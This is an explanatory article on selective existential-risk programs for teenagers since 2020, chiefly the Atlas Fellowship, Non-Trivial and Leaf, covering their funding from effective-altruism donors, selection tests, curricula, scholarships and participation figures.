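# Existential-risk programs for teenagers since 2020: the Atlas Fellowship, Non-Trivial and Leaf

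## What these programs are and why they appeared in 2022

Existential-risk programs for teenagers are courses, camps and fellowships for people of roughly 13 to 20 who have not yet started university. They are selective and free or nearly free for students, and existential risk is one of their main subjects. An existential risk is a threat that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or advanced AI that nobody can control. The programs seldom teach only existential risk. In its second year the Atlas Fellowship, the best known of them, taught everyone reasoning, markets and mathematical modeling, and offered electives on game theory, climate change and the risk from advanced AI.

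Atlas, Non-Trivial and the smaller Apollo Fellowship all appeared in 2022. Two free summer camps had already been teaching gifted teenagers similar material for years. But by 2022 far more money was available, and two overlapping movements had come to believe that a lack of money was no longer holding them back.

### More money than people

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Its donors fund malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, and research on AI. Many of its members are also longtermists, who think that protecting the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do today, so reducing existential risk is one of their highest priorities.

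According to *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, which had about 7,400 active members. The money had grown by around 37% a year since 2015, while membership had grown by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. To illustrate the gap, 80,000 Hours supposed that donors would employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each, and that a fund can pay out 2% of its value every year without shrinking. With 2,500 people and $10 billion, roughly the position in 2015, salaries would take $75 million of a $200 million annual income. With 7,500 people and $50 billion, roughly the position in 2021, they would take $225 million of $1 billion. On these assumptions, the annual surplus, which 80,000 Hours called a "funding overhang", had grown from $125 million to $775 million.

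80,000 Hours acknowledged that these were guesses and that the total "could easily be off by $10 billion". More than a third of it, $16.5 billion, was the paper wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. 80,000 Hours warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. The argument holds without that stake, because the remaining $29.6 billion would still yield about $590 million a year on the same assumptions, more than twice the wage bill.

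The argument is weaker given which people were missing. 80,000 Hours thought the shortage of people who could think of ways to spend large sums well, run big projects and evaluate grants had worsened. Sixteen-year-olds could not fill such posts soon, so a program for teenagers could ease the shortage only after many years. The phrase "funding overhang" also misled people. In a talk that October, which 80,000 Hours published as *The growth of effective altruism*, the speaker said the phrase was probably a mistake, because plentiful money did not mean that any given project could easily raise funds.

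The rationality community reached a similar view. It grew up around the website LessWrong and the Sequences, a long series of essays there by Eliezer Yudkowsky that use cognitive science and probability theory to teach clearer thinking. Its main teaching organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran workshops for adults. In an appeal to donors at the end of 2015, CFAR wrote that "we do not yet have the talent necessary to win", meaning to solve the world's largest problems, and that people of the caliber it had in mind arguably did not exist yet. Effective altruists mostly talked of finding and recruiting able people, but CFAR thought somebody would have to train them first and was raising money to do so.

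One reason to think such people were missing, and not merely undiscovered, comes from *Why CFAR's Mission?* (Salamon 2016). Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued there that people with enormous amounts of rationality, competence and concern for the world would already be having an effect on its problems. One reader objected that a large effect also takes luck and a gift for persuading people who do not reason carefully. Another replied that if luck matters, the world needs more capable people, since some of them will be lucky. This reply addresses luck but not persuasion, a skill that a talent for mathematics does not provide.

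Salamon also explained why CFAR taught through rationality camps, which were short residential courses in habits of reasoning such as estimating probabilities and checking one's own beliefs. CFAR had tried one-hour and three-hour classes and single-day events. Participants were far more likely to give a high score to the question "are you glad you came?" after several days of living together, away from email and ordinary commitments, and the staff thought they absorbed more. This is evidence only of enjoyment and of the teachers' impressions. When a skeptical reader pointed out that the usual advice on learning favors practice spread over time, Salamon granted that a workshop would be the wrong way to teach facts, but said it had worked better for teaching ways of thinking than anything else CFAR had tried.

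### SPARC and ESPR

CFAR preferred students of science and mathematics to, for instance, future politicians. Salamon reasoned that these students were likely to do something useful if they thought well, and were also comparatively easy to help. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) applied this approach to high-school students. An alumnus recalls in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR started the program to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its aims later broadened.

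SPARC has run every year since 2012. When Open Philanthropy examined it in 2016, it was a two-week camp with no full-time staff and a budget of about $90,000. Nearly all its instructors were volunteers, including doctoral students in computer science and AI, and many of its students had scored near the top of national or international mathematics competitions. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the grantmaker through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do most of their giving. It gave SPARC $304,000 over two years and said it hoped, among other things, that the camp would make students more aware of effective altruism and the risks from advanced AI. It also said that it could not easily assess the camp's effects, because the camp was young and its students were still at school, and that it relied largely on its high opinion of the instructors.

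The camp has changed little in scale. According to its recent appeal for donations on Manifund, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, it takes about 30 students for about 11 days and costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or at most $5,000 a student. Attendance is free. A former trader teaches a class on markets, and people who have worked at AI safety training programs teach classes on AI safety. Students also run their own activities, and one group built a zip line to carry food between two buildings.

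The European version began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for which Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, set aside $120,000. It became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* describes the early program as a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. The age range is the same today. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, from FABRIC, the organization behind ESPR, advertises eleven days in Somerset, England, with free lodging and meals and help with travel for some students. Subjects range from game theory and cryptography to styles of communication. FABRIC also runs a sister camp on AI and minds for students up to 21.

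Both camps offered a free place and interesting company, but no large cash award. They recruited mostly young people already identified through mathematics competitions, which kept selection costs low and the intake narrow.

### The funding climate of early 2022

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked the public for more programs of this kind. It wanted them to reach people aged 15 to 25 with unusual talent in science, economics, philosophy, writing or debate. The programs would teach them about effective altruism, rationality or global catastrophes, and introduce them to people already working on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy named SPARC and ESPR as examples and said there was room for many more. It especially encouraged ideas that could grow to reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of people a year.

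Its case for starting young rested partly on common sense, since young people have fewer commitments to give up, and partly on an Open Philanthropy survey. The survey covered about 200 people whom Open Philanthropy's advisers thought capable of good work on the long-term future. On average, they had first encountered the ideas of effective altruism at 20, and about a quarter had encountered them by 18. When asked the best age to encounter them, they said 16 on average. Many said an earlier start would have helped them plan their time at university, including what to study.

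The survey cannot be used to estimate how often early contact works. Most of the respondents had recently changed careers in a direction that Open Philanthropy approved of, and anyone who heard the same ideas at 16 and was not interested was unlikely to be in the sample. Some other projects in high schools had reported less success. Open Philanthropy set those results aside because the projects had not aimed at especially promising students. That distinction is reasonable, but it left SPARC and ESPR as nearly the only precedents.

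Open Philanthropy's call included invented examples, one of which was a one-week summer program in Berkeley, California, that came with a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates. Open Philanthropy warned that large sums attract applicants who want only the money, so a program would need essays and interviews to find the ones with a real interest. It also described work with young people as a "sensitive area", in which a badly run program could harm them by putting them in environments where they had bad experiences.

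A year later Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, counted 94 applications to the scheme, about 24 of which had nothing to do with effective altruism or the long-term future. Open Philanthropy had funded 25 of the others and given out more than $5 million. Eli Rose, who worked on these grants, wrote that the number and quality of applications, rather than available funding, limited the scheme. Funding for the older camps also grew. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) lists an August 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy of $700,000 over two years for SPARC, up from $304,000 for 2016 and 2017.

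By then there was a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He had set out at 20 to earn as much as possible to give it away. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Two years earlier, 80,000 Hours had estimated the whole movement's annual giving at about $420 million. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, already knew the teenage camps because he had looked into SPARC for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

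The Future Fund wanted what it called "massively scalable" projects, meaning projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. It asked on its application form how much money a project could use each year at its largest. Its main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money away on that scale. "Empowering Exceptional People" was one of its areas of interest, along with AI, biological risk and economic growth. It hoped to free outstanding students, as well as professionals and academics, to work on protecting the long-term future.

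A camp like SPARC can't easily absorb large grants, because it costs little to run and each additional camp needs its own team of gifted instructors. Scholarships can use money much faster, since a hundred awards of $50,000 total $5 million. This may help explain why the Atlas Fellowship, the program both funders backed in 2022, combined a summer camp much like the older ones with $50,000 awards for about 100 students.

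### Four programs in outline

Atlas stopped operating in November 2023, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. Non-Trivial began in July 2022 as a website with lessons for teenagers, according to the dated list of posts in EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*. Its founder then added an online fellowship with small awards, which McIntyre announced in *Non-Trivial Fellowship* for people who had not yet reached university. *Online incubator with mentorship* describes its present format. Leaf, which runs guided courses, now shares a legal home with Non-Trivial. Leaf charges parents tuition on a sliding scale but waives it for any family that asks, as about 40% did in winter 2026, according to Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. The Apollo Fellowship, a camp for competitive debaters, is a borderline case because Open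 Philanthropy funded it for first-year college students as well as high-school students.

| Program | Start | Format | Ages | Award | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 2022 | Summer program in California with a scholarship | 14–19 | $50,000 each in 2022; $10,000 each in 2023 | Closed in November 2023 |
| Non-Trivial | July 2022, as a learning website | Online: four-week foundations program, then eight-week summer fellowship | 14–20 at first; now 14–19 | At first $500 each and up to $30,000 in prizes; in 2026, $21,000 in project grants and $42,000 in scholarships, shared among fellows | Running, under Leaf's legal umbrella |
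| Leaf | By the 2025–26 school year | Guided course of about six weeks; self-study for other applicants | Teenagers | Certificate, no cash | Running |
| Apollo Fellowship | By summer 2022 | Summer camp for competitive debaters | High school and first year of college | None announced | Unclear |

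## How the Atlas Fellowship chose, taught and paid its students

Atlas opened its first competition in the spring of 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner advertised it on Twitter on March 29, and applications closed 12 days later, on April 10. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, a summary of the charity's first tax filing, lists him as unpaid president. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, also carried the advertisement in *For high schoolers* (2022). The advertisement offered a $50,000 scholarship and a summer program in the San Francisco Bay Area on "big-picture thinking about science, philosophy, and the future".

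The Atlas Fellowship's own announcement followed on LessWrong on April 3. It named three founders, Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx, and invited high-school students and others aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world to apply. Anyone who first read about the program there had a week to apply, which favored students who already followed such sites or had a teacher or friend who did.

Vollmer called Atlas a "talent search program", meaning its main purpose was to find unusually able people whom nobody else would have found or supported. Its content drew partly on progress studies, a small field concerned with why science, technology and living standards advance and how to speed them up. For a while the founders' working title was the Progress Fellowship. This interest in progress helps explain why a program with funders worried about human extinction also had classes on how countries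 escape poverty.

### What winners received

Atlas promised each of about 100 fellows $50,000 and a free place at an 11-day summer program. It also offered them coaching for applications to top universities, from tutors who reportedly earned $200 to $300 an hour, and the chance to draw on a $1 million fund for their projects. Up to 500 finalists who did not win would get $1,000 and five books. A parallel scheme, Atlas India, offered its fellows $12,000 each.

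Assuming about 20 fellows in India, Atlas offered students up to $6.74 million in total. Of that, $5 million was for the large scholarships and $500,000 was for finalists, who outnumbered fellows five to one. An applicant who narrowly missed a fellowship got $49,000 less than one who narrowly won.

Atlas put each fellow's award, after tax, into a trust fund that its staff managed, so a 16-year-old could not take the money home from camp. From age 18, the fellow could request part of the money each year, stating the amount and purpose, and Atlas would send the rest after the fellow's first degree. Alternatively, the fellow could take it all as a lump sum.

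The yearly requests helped protect fellows from scholarship displacement, the practice at many colleges of cutting financial aid when a student wins money elsewhere. If a college offers $30,000 a year and the student declares an outside award of $10,000, the college may lower its offer to $20,000, so only the college benefits. Fellows could avoid some of this by drawing small sums in the years and for the purposes that suited them.

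The purpose of the money is less clear. One founder said it was for educational purposes only. Atlas's FAQ called it "professional development funding" and gave a broader list of uses: travel, textbooks, technology, tuition, and support during unpaid internships. The rules contained no apparent check on how a fellow spent a lump sum, and even under the yearly option, Atlas sent the remainder after graduation. They therefore did little to stop an adult fellow from spending the money on something else.

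Few fellows seem to have collected their money quickly. Early in 2023 one of them wrote that many had not touched it, while some had spent a few thousand dollars and others had paid for a first semester of college. This fits the accounts. According to Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, which reproduces the 2023 tax filing, Atlas still owed $3.1 million in grants at the end of that year. Its 2023 awards had a face value of about $1.1 million, so roughly $2 million of the debt probably dated from 2022. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, another summary of the filings, describes Atlas still paying scholarships in 2024, after it had closed, to fellows who submitted requests for approved academic or professional expenses, so staff were approving at least some of the spending.

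### Finding applicants

Atlas paid $500 to anyone whose nominee won a fellowship, as a reward for publicizing the program. When Atlas announced the reward, a reader worried that people would write glowing references for students who did not deserve them. Atlas replied that nominations did not affect its decisions and that it did not ask applicants for them.

Teachers did some of that work too. *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, a 2022 report from the Perse, a private school in Cambridge, England, describes how four of its pupils won places. An assistant director of studies had told three of them about Atlas, and a languages teacher told the fourth, who had taken part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. The school won four of about 100 places in a worldwide competition, which shows how much could depend on a well-informed teacher. It may also show that the school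 had very able pupils, and the report doesn't include enough information to separate the two explanations.

The published criteria were broader than test scores. On its website the Atlas Fellowship (2023) listed four traits and said that a promising applicant probably had at least three:

- Intellectual ability, which a student might show through original research, a demanding personal project, competition medals, or a score of at least 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test.
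- Agency, the habit of inventing and pursuing one's own solutions without being told to.
- An affinity for truth, which meant looking for ideas that challenged one's opinions and changing one's mind when the evidence called for it.
- Intellectual curiosity, for which Atlas's examples included a deep knowledge of plants or of the customs of medieval Chinese peasants.

Students from unusual backgrounds who had no medals or scores to show could try the problems in the application. Atlas told them that anyone who could solve the problems would do well.

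An alternative list is still on the same website. Its example of high ability is a place in the top 1,000 of India's main engineering entrance exam, so Atlas probably wrote it for Atlas India. The list also includes careful thought about one's values and actions, a readiness to take ideas seriously, and an interest in rationality and cognition. These criteria come closer to describing someone who would already fit into the rationality community. In its second year, Atlas said it selected for rationality, intelligence and agency, not for agreement with particular values.

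### Three stages of selection

In 2023, applicants began with a form that took 30 to 60 minutes. Atlas judged these forms as they arrived and replied within three weeks. Those who passed went on to a written application, which took two to five hours, and then a half-hour video interview, sometimes with further individual or group interviews. All the stages together took an applicant 3 to 7.5 hours. Atlas closed the first form on May 14 and the written stage on May 16. Interviews ran from May 22 to 28, and Atlas planned to announce the results on June 10.

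The first form tested reasoning with short problems, one of which the Atlas Fellowship used on its website to invite applications. In it, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. The question is whether anyone with gene A is analyzing the genes of someone without it. Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow* lists the possible answers as "yes", "no" and "can't say".

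"Can't say" is tempting, because the puzzle leaves out a fact that seems essential. But Carmen either has the gene or does not, and a solver can try both possibilities:

- If Carmen has gene A, then Carmen, who has it, is analyzing Darius, who lacks it.
- If Carmen lacks gene A, then Brett, who has it, is analyzing Carmen, who lacks it.

The answer is yes in both cases. The missing fact only determines which pair makes it true. The same reasoning would work with any number of unknown people between Brett and Darius, because a chain that starts with someone who has the gene and ends with someone who lacks it must include a person with the gene directly followed by a person without it. Aisha is irrelevant, since a person without the gene cannot be the analyst the question asks about.

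Psychologists have long used a version of this puzzle, about married and unmarried people looking at one another, to study how readily people give up on a problem they could solve. It suits a program that wanted careful as well as quick thinkers. But it was a weak filter, because Atlas had published it and anybody could look up the answer. Most of the filtering at this stage must have come from the unpublished problems.

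The written application was harder to prepare for. The Atlas Fellowship asked for "fresh and weird arguments" and solutions to puzzles, and warned that it did not want polished essays. One question was whether aliens are more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. Nobody knows the answer, so applicants had to reason from things they did know. For instance, taste depends on which chemicals a body needs or must avoid, and an alien body might need different ones.

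Pupils at the Perse remembered other questions. One asked them to choose an unsolved problem and describe how they would begin working on it. The pupil who recalled it said that the thought process mattered more than the answer. Another asked them to predict the number of people in the year 3000, including "digital people", meaning human minds copied onto computers. One successful applicant gave a range that went up to 50 quintillion, or 50 billion billion. In the interviews, some applicants had to expand on their written answers, while others got new problems on the spot, in subjects from physics to economics.

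A fellow from 2022 recalled that applicants also had to analyze an essay on the risk from AI and make a counterargument to it. This exposed even unsuccessful applicants to the topic, and the large amount of money at stake gave them a strong reason to read the essay closely. Asking for a counterargument at least invited them to disagree.

### Eleven days in Berkeley

Atlas held four of its 2022 sessions between June 12 and August 25 in a former fraternity house beside the University of California, Berkeley, and a fifth near Oxford, England. Each session was a rationality camp much like SPARC or ESPR, but it included slightly more economics and had much more money.

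In the second year, everyone took classes on reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling, agency and integrity. Electives included the risk from advanced AI, machine learning, ending poverty and mathematical puzzles.

A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough calculation that breaks an unknown number into parts that one can guess. To estimate the number of school buses in the United States, for example, one can start with the country's roughly 50 million schoolchildren. If half of them take a bus and each bus carries 50, there would be about 500,000 buses, which is close to the real figure. Errors in the separate guesses often partly cancel out, and even when they do not, the estimate shows which guess matters most.

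Bayesian reasoning is a way of changing one's mind by the right amount. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a card player thinks there is a 20% chance that an opponent is bluffing. The opponent scratches an ear during 60% of bluffs and 15% of honest hands. The probability of a bluff with a scratch is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, and the probability of an honest hand with a scratch is 0.8 × 0.15, also 12%. Once the player sees the scratch, the two explanations are equally likely, so the chance of a bluff has risen from 20% to 50%. People often treat such evidence as proof, or ignore it.

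Prediction markets turned these habits into a game. People trade contracts that pay out only if some event happens. If a contract that pays 100 points for an on-time dinner sells for 70, the price implies a chance of about 70%. A student who thinks the chance is 90% should buy, and will gain 20 points on average if that judgment is right. A student who claims to be 90% sure but won't buy at 70 may be less sure than they claim.

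Manifold, a prediction market company, informally agreed to set up private markets for Atlas for $15,000. Its planning notes describe separate markets for each of four groups of 20 to 30 students, and a class on the third day about why markets are good at combining what different people know. Students were then to bet on questions that would be settled within the hour and on questions about the camp, such as whether dinner would arrive on time.

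Atlas banned dollars from these games, so students would bet with the camp's own currency, called clips. They earned clips by solving puzzles and by turning up for a daily challenge that involved a real problem. Clips existed both as beads in drawstring bags and as balances on Discord, the messaging service, and the instructors exchanged one for the other. Students could spend them on prizes, such as a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. The organizers took the idea partly from the trading firm Jane Street, where employees practice betting on their beliefs. This account comes from planning notes, so the sessions may have differed in detail, though one fellow later recalled playing board games and laser tag and, in between, hunting for mispriced bets in prediction markets.

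Much of the program had nothing to do with existential risk. The website's sample questions for it included how to make the most of college, when language models would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and what China's history can teach about ending poverty. Atlas said it aimed more to help students grow intellectually and as entrepreneurs than to change their career plans, and that it chose instructors who would help students clarify their own values without trying to change them.

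Open Philanthropy, Atlas's largest funder, had a more specific aim. It made its first grant to Atlas, of $5 million, to help students pursue "highly impactful careers", and counted the grant as part of its work to enlarge the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. Atlas could teach general reasoning to every student while Open Philanthropy hoped this would lead some of them to work on AI or pandemics. But Atlas also chose which problems to present to the students, and it included those Open Philanthropy cared about.

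Fellows stayed in touch afterward on Discord and could join eight-week projects, which they ran themselves with help from Atlas staff. A group might model the spread of an infectious disease with a professor, study deep learning (the method behind modern AI) with a tutor, or read essays on meaning and belonging. Atlas also gave fast grants to fellows who wanted to learn or build something, and worked with a venture capital firm, Metaplanet, to invest in fellows' start-ups. It hired at least one fellow from the first session as a junior counselor for the last two sessions of the same summer.

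### How many people took part in 2022

Atlas counted 111 fellows from 18 countries across its five sessions. Impala, drawing on the tax filing, gives 106 participants, with 8 to 31 in each session. Cause IQ also gives 106, but it summarizes the same filing, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programs to high-school students and advises them on getting into selective ones, gave a larger figure. It wrote that Atlas had chosen 128 fellows from over 7,000 applicants, or 1.8%. The company cited no source, and neither Atlas's website nor the summaries of its tax filings give a number of applicants. When Lumiere updated its page in September 2025, it still told readers to expect applications for 2024, though Atlas had closed long before.

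The figure of 128 is still plausible as the number of people selected. In 2023 Atlas gave scholarships to 99 fellows, but only 88 students attended. If the same share had attended in 2022, 128 awards would have produced about 114 participants, close to Atlas's own count. Some of the 128 may also have been fellows of Atlas India. Lumiere is the only source for the figure of 7,000 applicants. If it is right, more than 98% of applicants did not receive the large award, and most of them would not have become finalists either.

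### The smaller awards of 2023

Atlas ran the competition again in 2023 with much less money for awards. FTX had collapsed the previous November, and Open Philanthropy was the only funder that Atlas named.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship for each fellow | $50,000 ($12,000 at Atlas India) | $10,000 |
| Finalists planned | Up to 500 | Up to 100 |
| Award for each finalist | $1,000 and five books | $1,000 and one book |
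| Minimum age | 14 | 13 |
| Sessions held | Four in Berkeley and one near Oxford | Three in Berkeley |
| Students attending | 106 or 111 | 88 |

Excluding Atlas India and the project fund, the maximum students could win in total fell from $5.5 million to $1.1 million. The rest of the offer changed less. Fellows still got the free program, with travel and visas paid for, along with mentors, admissions coaching and access to the project fund. They still had to spend the scholarship on education or professional development, such as tuition, tutoring, equipment for a project, or travel to a conference.

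The Atlas Fellowship announced a "special focus on artificial intelligence" for the year. Its description of the 11 days put AI first, followed by US-China relations, the study of possible futures, and the students' own career plans. But the class on the risk from advanced AI remained optional, so how much fellows heard about that risk depended partly on which classes they chose and partly on conversations outside class.

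Atlas scheduled sessions for July and August and said it would add more in November and December if it received enough strong applications. Intellispect reports that Atlas held three sessions, so it seems to have added one. The sessions lasted 9 to 11 days and had 21 to 35 students each. They had 88 students in total, so at least 11 of the 99 scholarship winners did not attend that year. Atlas had planned to give smaller awards to 100 finalists and gave them to 134.

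In the filing, Atlas reported about $572,000 in grants to individuals in the United States and $422,000 to people and organizations abroad. The foreign figure may include support for projects in India and Indonesia, such as a network of air-quality sensors and an educational platform for children. Even so, it suggests that a large share of the scholarships went to students from outside the United States, as the founders had intended.

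## How Non-Trivial, Leaf and smaller programs work

Non-Trivial opened its first fellowship in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. Fellows worked from home for eight weeks and met online, so Non-Trivial didn't have to rent a house or pay for flights. It paid each participant $500, compared with the $50,000 an Atlas fellow had won that summer. Its founder, Peter McIntyre, had spent five years at 80,000 Hours, where he set up the career advising service and the job board.

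Each fellow started a research, policy or entrepreneurial project meant to do a great deal of good, with expert help in choosing it. The best projects shared up to $30,000 in prizes, and McIntyre said the winners would be chosen based on progress, promise and presentation. Applicants needed no background in effective altruism, because McIntyre cared more about whether they could become interested in a project that might change the world.

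The first cohort was for teenagers in Britain and the EU. One reader of the announcement pointed out that it would run during the school year, when many of them needed very high grades to get into university and had little time to spare. The next fellowship was in the summer, as were those in 2024 and 2026.

### A project from question to prize

In the summer of 2023 a team of fellows asked how the leading AI companies could better protect their most advanced models from theft, destruction and other breaches. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers produced by expensive training, but copying the file costs almost nothing. A thief could run the model on other computers and remove the developer's safeguards, so even a company that was careful about releasing a model could lose control of it in a break-in.

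The question suited teenagers because they could work on it without training a model or having access to a laboratory. The team wrote a policy proposal and a list of promising security practices, and presented both to the judges. The proposal could make a model safer only if a company adopted it. The team won first prize in the main competition and in a separate challenge on AI governance, worth $17,000 in all. One member, commenting on a Non-Trivial job advertisement, described the project and said that feedback from McIntyre and the program's facilitators had been especially valuable.

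The fellowship now takes students through such a project in a set order. According to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, a page in an online directory for students, they find a project, study the problem in depth, refine their idea and build a small first version to test whether the idea can work. They then improve it in several rounds and present it at a "Demo Day". They can work alone or in a team, and a facilitator mentors each of them.

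Many of the projects have little to do with existential risk. Non-Trivial gave seven examples in its review of 2024. One was a technology for removing particles from the upper atmosphere, which could help if a volcanic eruption or nuclear war darkened the sky. Another was an improved model of how epidemics spread. The others included a forecast for dengue fever, a way to detect plant diseases, and a method of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from how a person walks.

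This range is surprising because, in its 2023 job advertisement, Non-Trivial described its mission as building a community to work on whatever problems were most urgent, and named "existential risks like advanced AI" as the current ones. But in 2024 its staff reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, particularly about effective altruism. They rewrote the curriculum and worksheets, added criticism of the movement, and changed the judging rules so that no problem counted for more than another. For 2025, their main measure of critical engagement was whether students agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research." Existential risk seems to have remained a major reason for running the program, but students could spend their eight weeks on other problems.

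The summer 2024 fellowship also had well-known guests, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Peter Singer. Fellows rated the question-and-answer sessions 8.1 out of 10 for usefulness, the same as the chat server where they talked. Their rating of the worksheets for choosing a project rose from 6.8 to 7.8 after staff rewrote three of them.

### The stages in 2026

In 2024 Non-Trivial added a shorter program for promising applicants who had not won a fellowship place. It is now called the Research Foundations Program and is the first stage for everyone. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* describes four weeks of worksheets and online discussion in which students examine their values, compare global problems, decide which matter most, and plan a career. Those who finish get a certificate and a free book. Non-Trivial then picks its summer fellows from the participants,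 so staff can see a month of a student's work before assigning a mentor.

| Stage in 2026 | Months | Accepted | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Foundations Program | February–March | 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9%) | 417 (78.4%) |
| Fellowship | June–August | 137, from 26 countries | 125 (91.2%) |

If all 137 fellows came through the first stage that year, about a third of the students who finished it went on to the summer, and 3.6% of applicants became fellows.

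The strongest fellows go on to a third stage. In 2025, these "research scholars" worked with a leading researcher for at least 10 hours a week over 12 weeks, from August to November. For 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial advertised three scholarships of $10,000, at least $2,000 for every other scholar, and research, university and career support tailored to each student.

Non-Trivial has changed how it divides its money among fellows. In July 2025, according to the EA Forum, every fellow received $2,000. In 2026 fellows could instead apply for $1,000 project grants, and the large scholarships went to winners. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported totals of $21,000 in grants and $42,000 in scholarships, which would be consistent with 21 grants, three scholarships of $10,000 and six of $2,000. Non-Trivial also added a $7,000 pool for special prizes. The total was about $510 per fellow, almost exactly the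 flat payment of 2022, but a fellow could now receive nothing.

### The puzzle test

Applicants to Non-Trivial do not need research experience or a project idea. In 2025, according to Borderless, they began with 25 minutes of brainteasers and 20 minutes of puzzles on subjects such as probability and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Non-Trivial invited some of them to a semi-final, where they answered critical-thinking questions and discussed their wish to make a difference.

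The original test also asked for synonyms and analogies. The reader who had questioned the timing of the first fellowship objected that synonyms are far easier for native English speakers. This was a serious fault in a program recruiting across the EU. The test showed applicants their scores, which the reader thought would encourage them to guess at the cutoff and train for the test, and could leave some feeling inadequate. For summer 2024, Non-Trivial described a test with sections on probability, brainteasers and game theory. These depend less on vocabulary, though they still favor students who have seen such puzzles in a mathematics club.

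Test scores have become more important to Non-Trivial over time. In its review of 2024, it said it should have tried to attract more top scorers, and it set a goal of raising their number from 53 to 100. In 2026 the median score of the students it accepted was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, so about half of them, or 266 students, scored at roughly that level or higher. Among 3,823 randomly chosen adults, about four would be expected to do so.

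The applicants were not a random sample, and many had probably practiced similar puzzles for competitions, which few adults have done. Selection also exaggerates the result. A score on one test is partly luck, so a group chosen for high scores would probably do somewhat worse on a second test.

Cheating could have raised the scores too, since an applicant at home can ask a friend or a chatbot for help. In 2026, Non-Trivial for the first time excluded applicants whose dishonesty it had verified. Excluding people who got high scores by cheating should lower the median, yet the median was higher than for any earlier cohort. This is some evidence that the students really were stronger, but it is limited because staff could exclude only applicants whose cheating they could prove.

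### A plan for 700 fellows

In late 2023 Non-Trivial had two staff. It had received more than 25,000 applications in under a year and wanted to be able to take 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024, 3.5 times as many as before. It advertised for someone to run the fellowship with a budget of about $1 million a year.

Non-Trivial planned to hold three cohorts in 2024 and take 350 fellows. It canceled two of the cohorts to make more progress on hiring but still missed its hiring targets, and it graduated 132 fellows, down from 161 the year before. It said it had overestimated its capacity. Many students had applied, and an online program can in principle add places cheaply, but each new group of fellows required finding and training facilitators.

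The program was about the same size in 2026 as in 2024, although Non-Trivial had lost its main funder and found another in between. In 2026, 417 students completed the first stage, compared with 420 in 2024, and 125 fellows finished. Applications fell to just over 10,000 in 2024, partly because of the canceled cohorts, and to 3,823 in 2026. The second fall is harder to explain, but the puzzle scores suggest that the program still had enough able students.

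### How Leaf gave up residential camps

Leaf is older than Non-Trivial, though its current courses are not. It began in Britain in 2021 with a residential pilot called "Building a Better Future". Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that the organizers wrote to about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students, all of whom attended. Jamie Harris, who had taught full-time for three years and then done research at a longtermist think tank, took over in 2022 and ran a second camp that summer.

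His most ambitious attempt was the 2023 Changemakers Fellowship, a week in an Oxford college for students aged 16 to 18, followed by mentoring. *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf* (Harris, 2023) described it as an exploration of "ambitious aims like preventing human extinction". The fellowship had 755 applicants for about 50 places, compared with 174 applicants the year before.

To his disappointment, Harris estimated that the week did about a third as much good for its cost as the 2022 camp, even though he had more experience and spent more time on it. When a follow-up survey also found smaller changes in the students than he had hoped, he stopped running residential programs indefinitely.

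By then Harris had a cheaper alternative, a five-week online course for history students called *History to Shape History*, which had finished that autumn. Its students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as those who had gone to Oxford. CFAR had concluded years earlier that people absorbed more when they lived together for several days. Harris's experience is evidence against paying for teenagers to do this, although he was comparing self-reports from two different groups of students.

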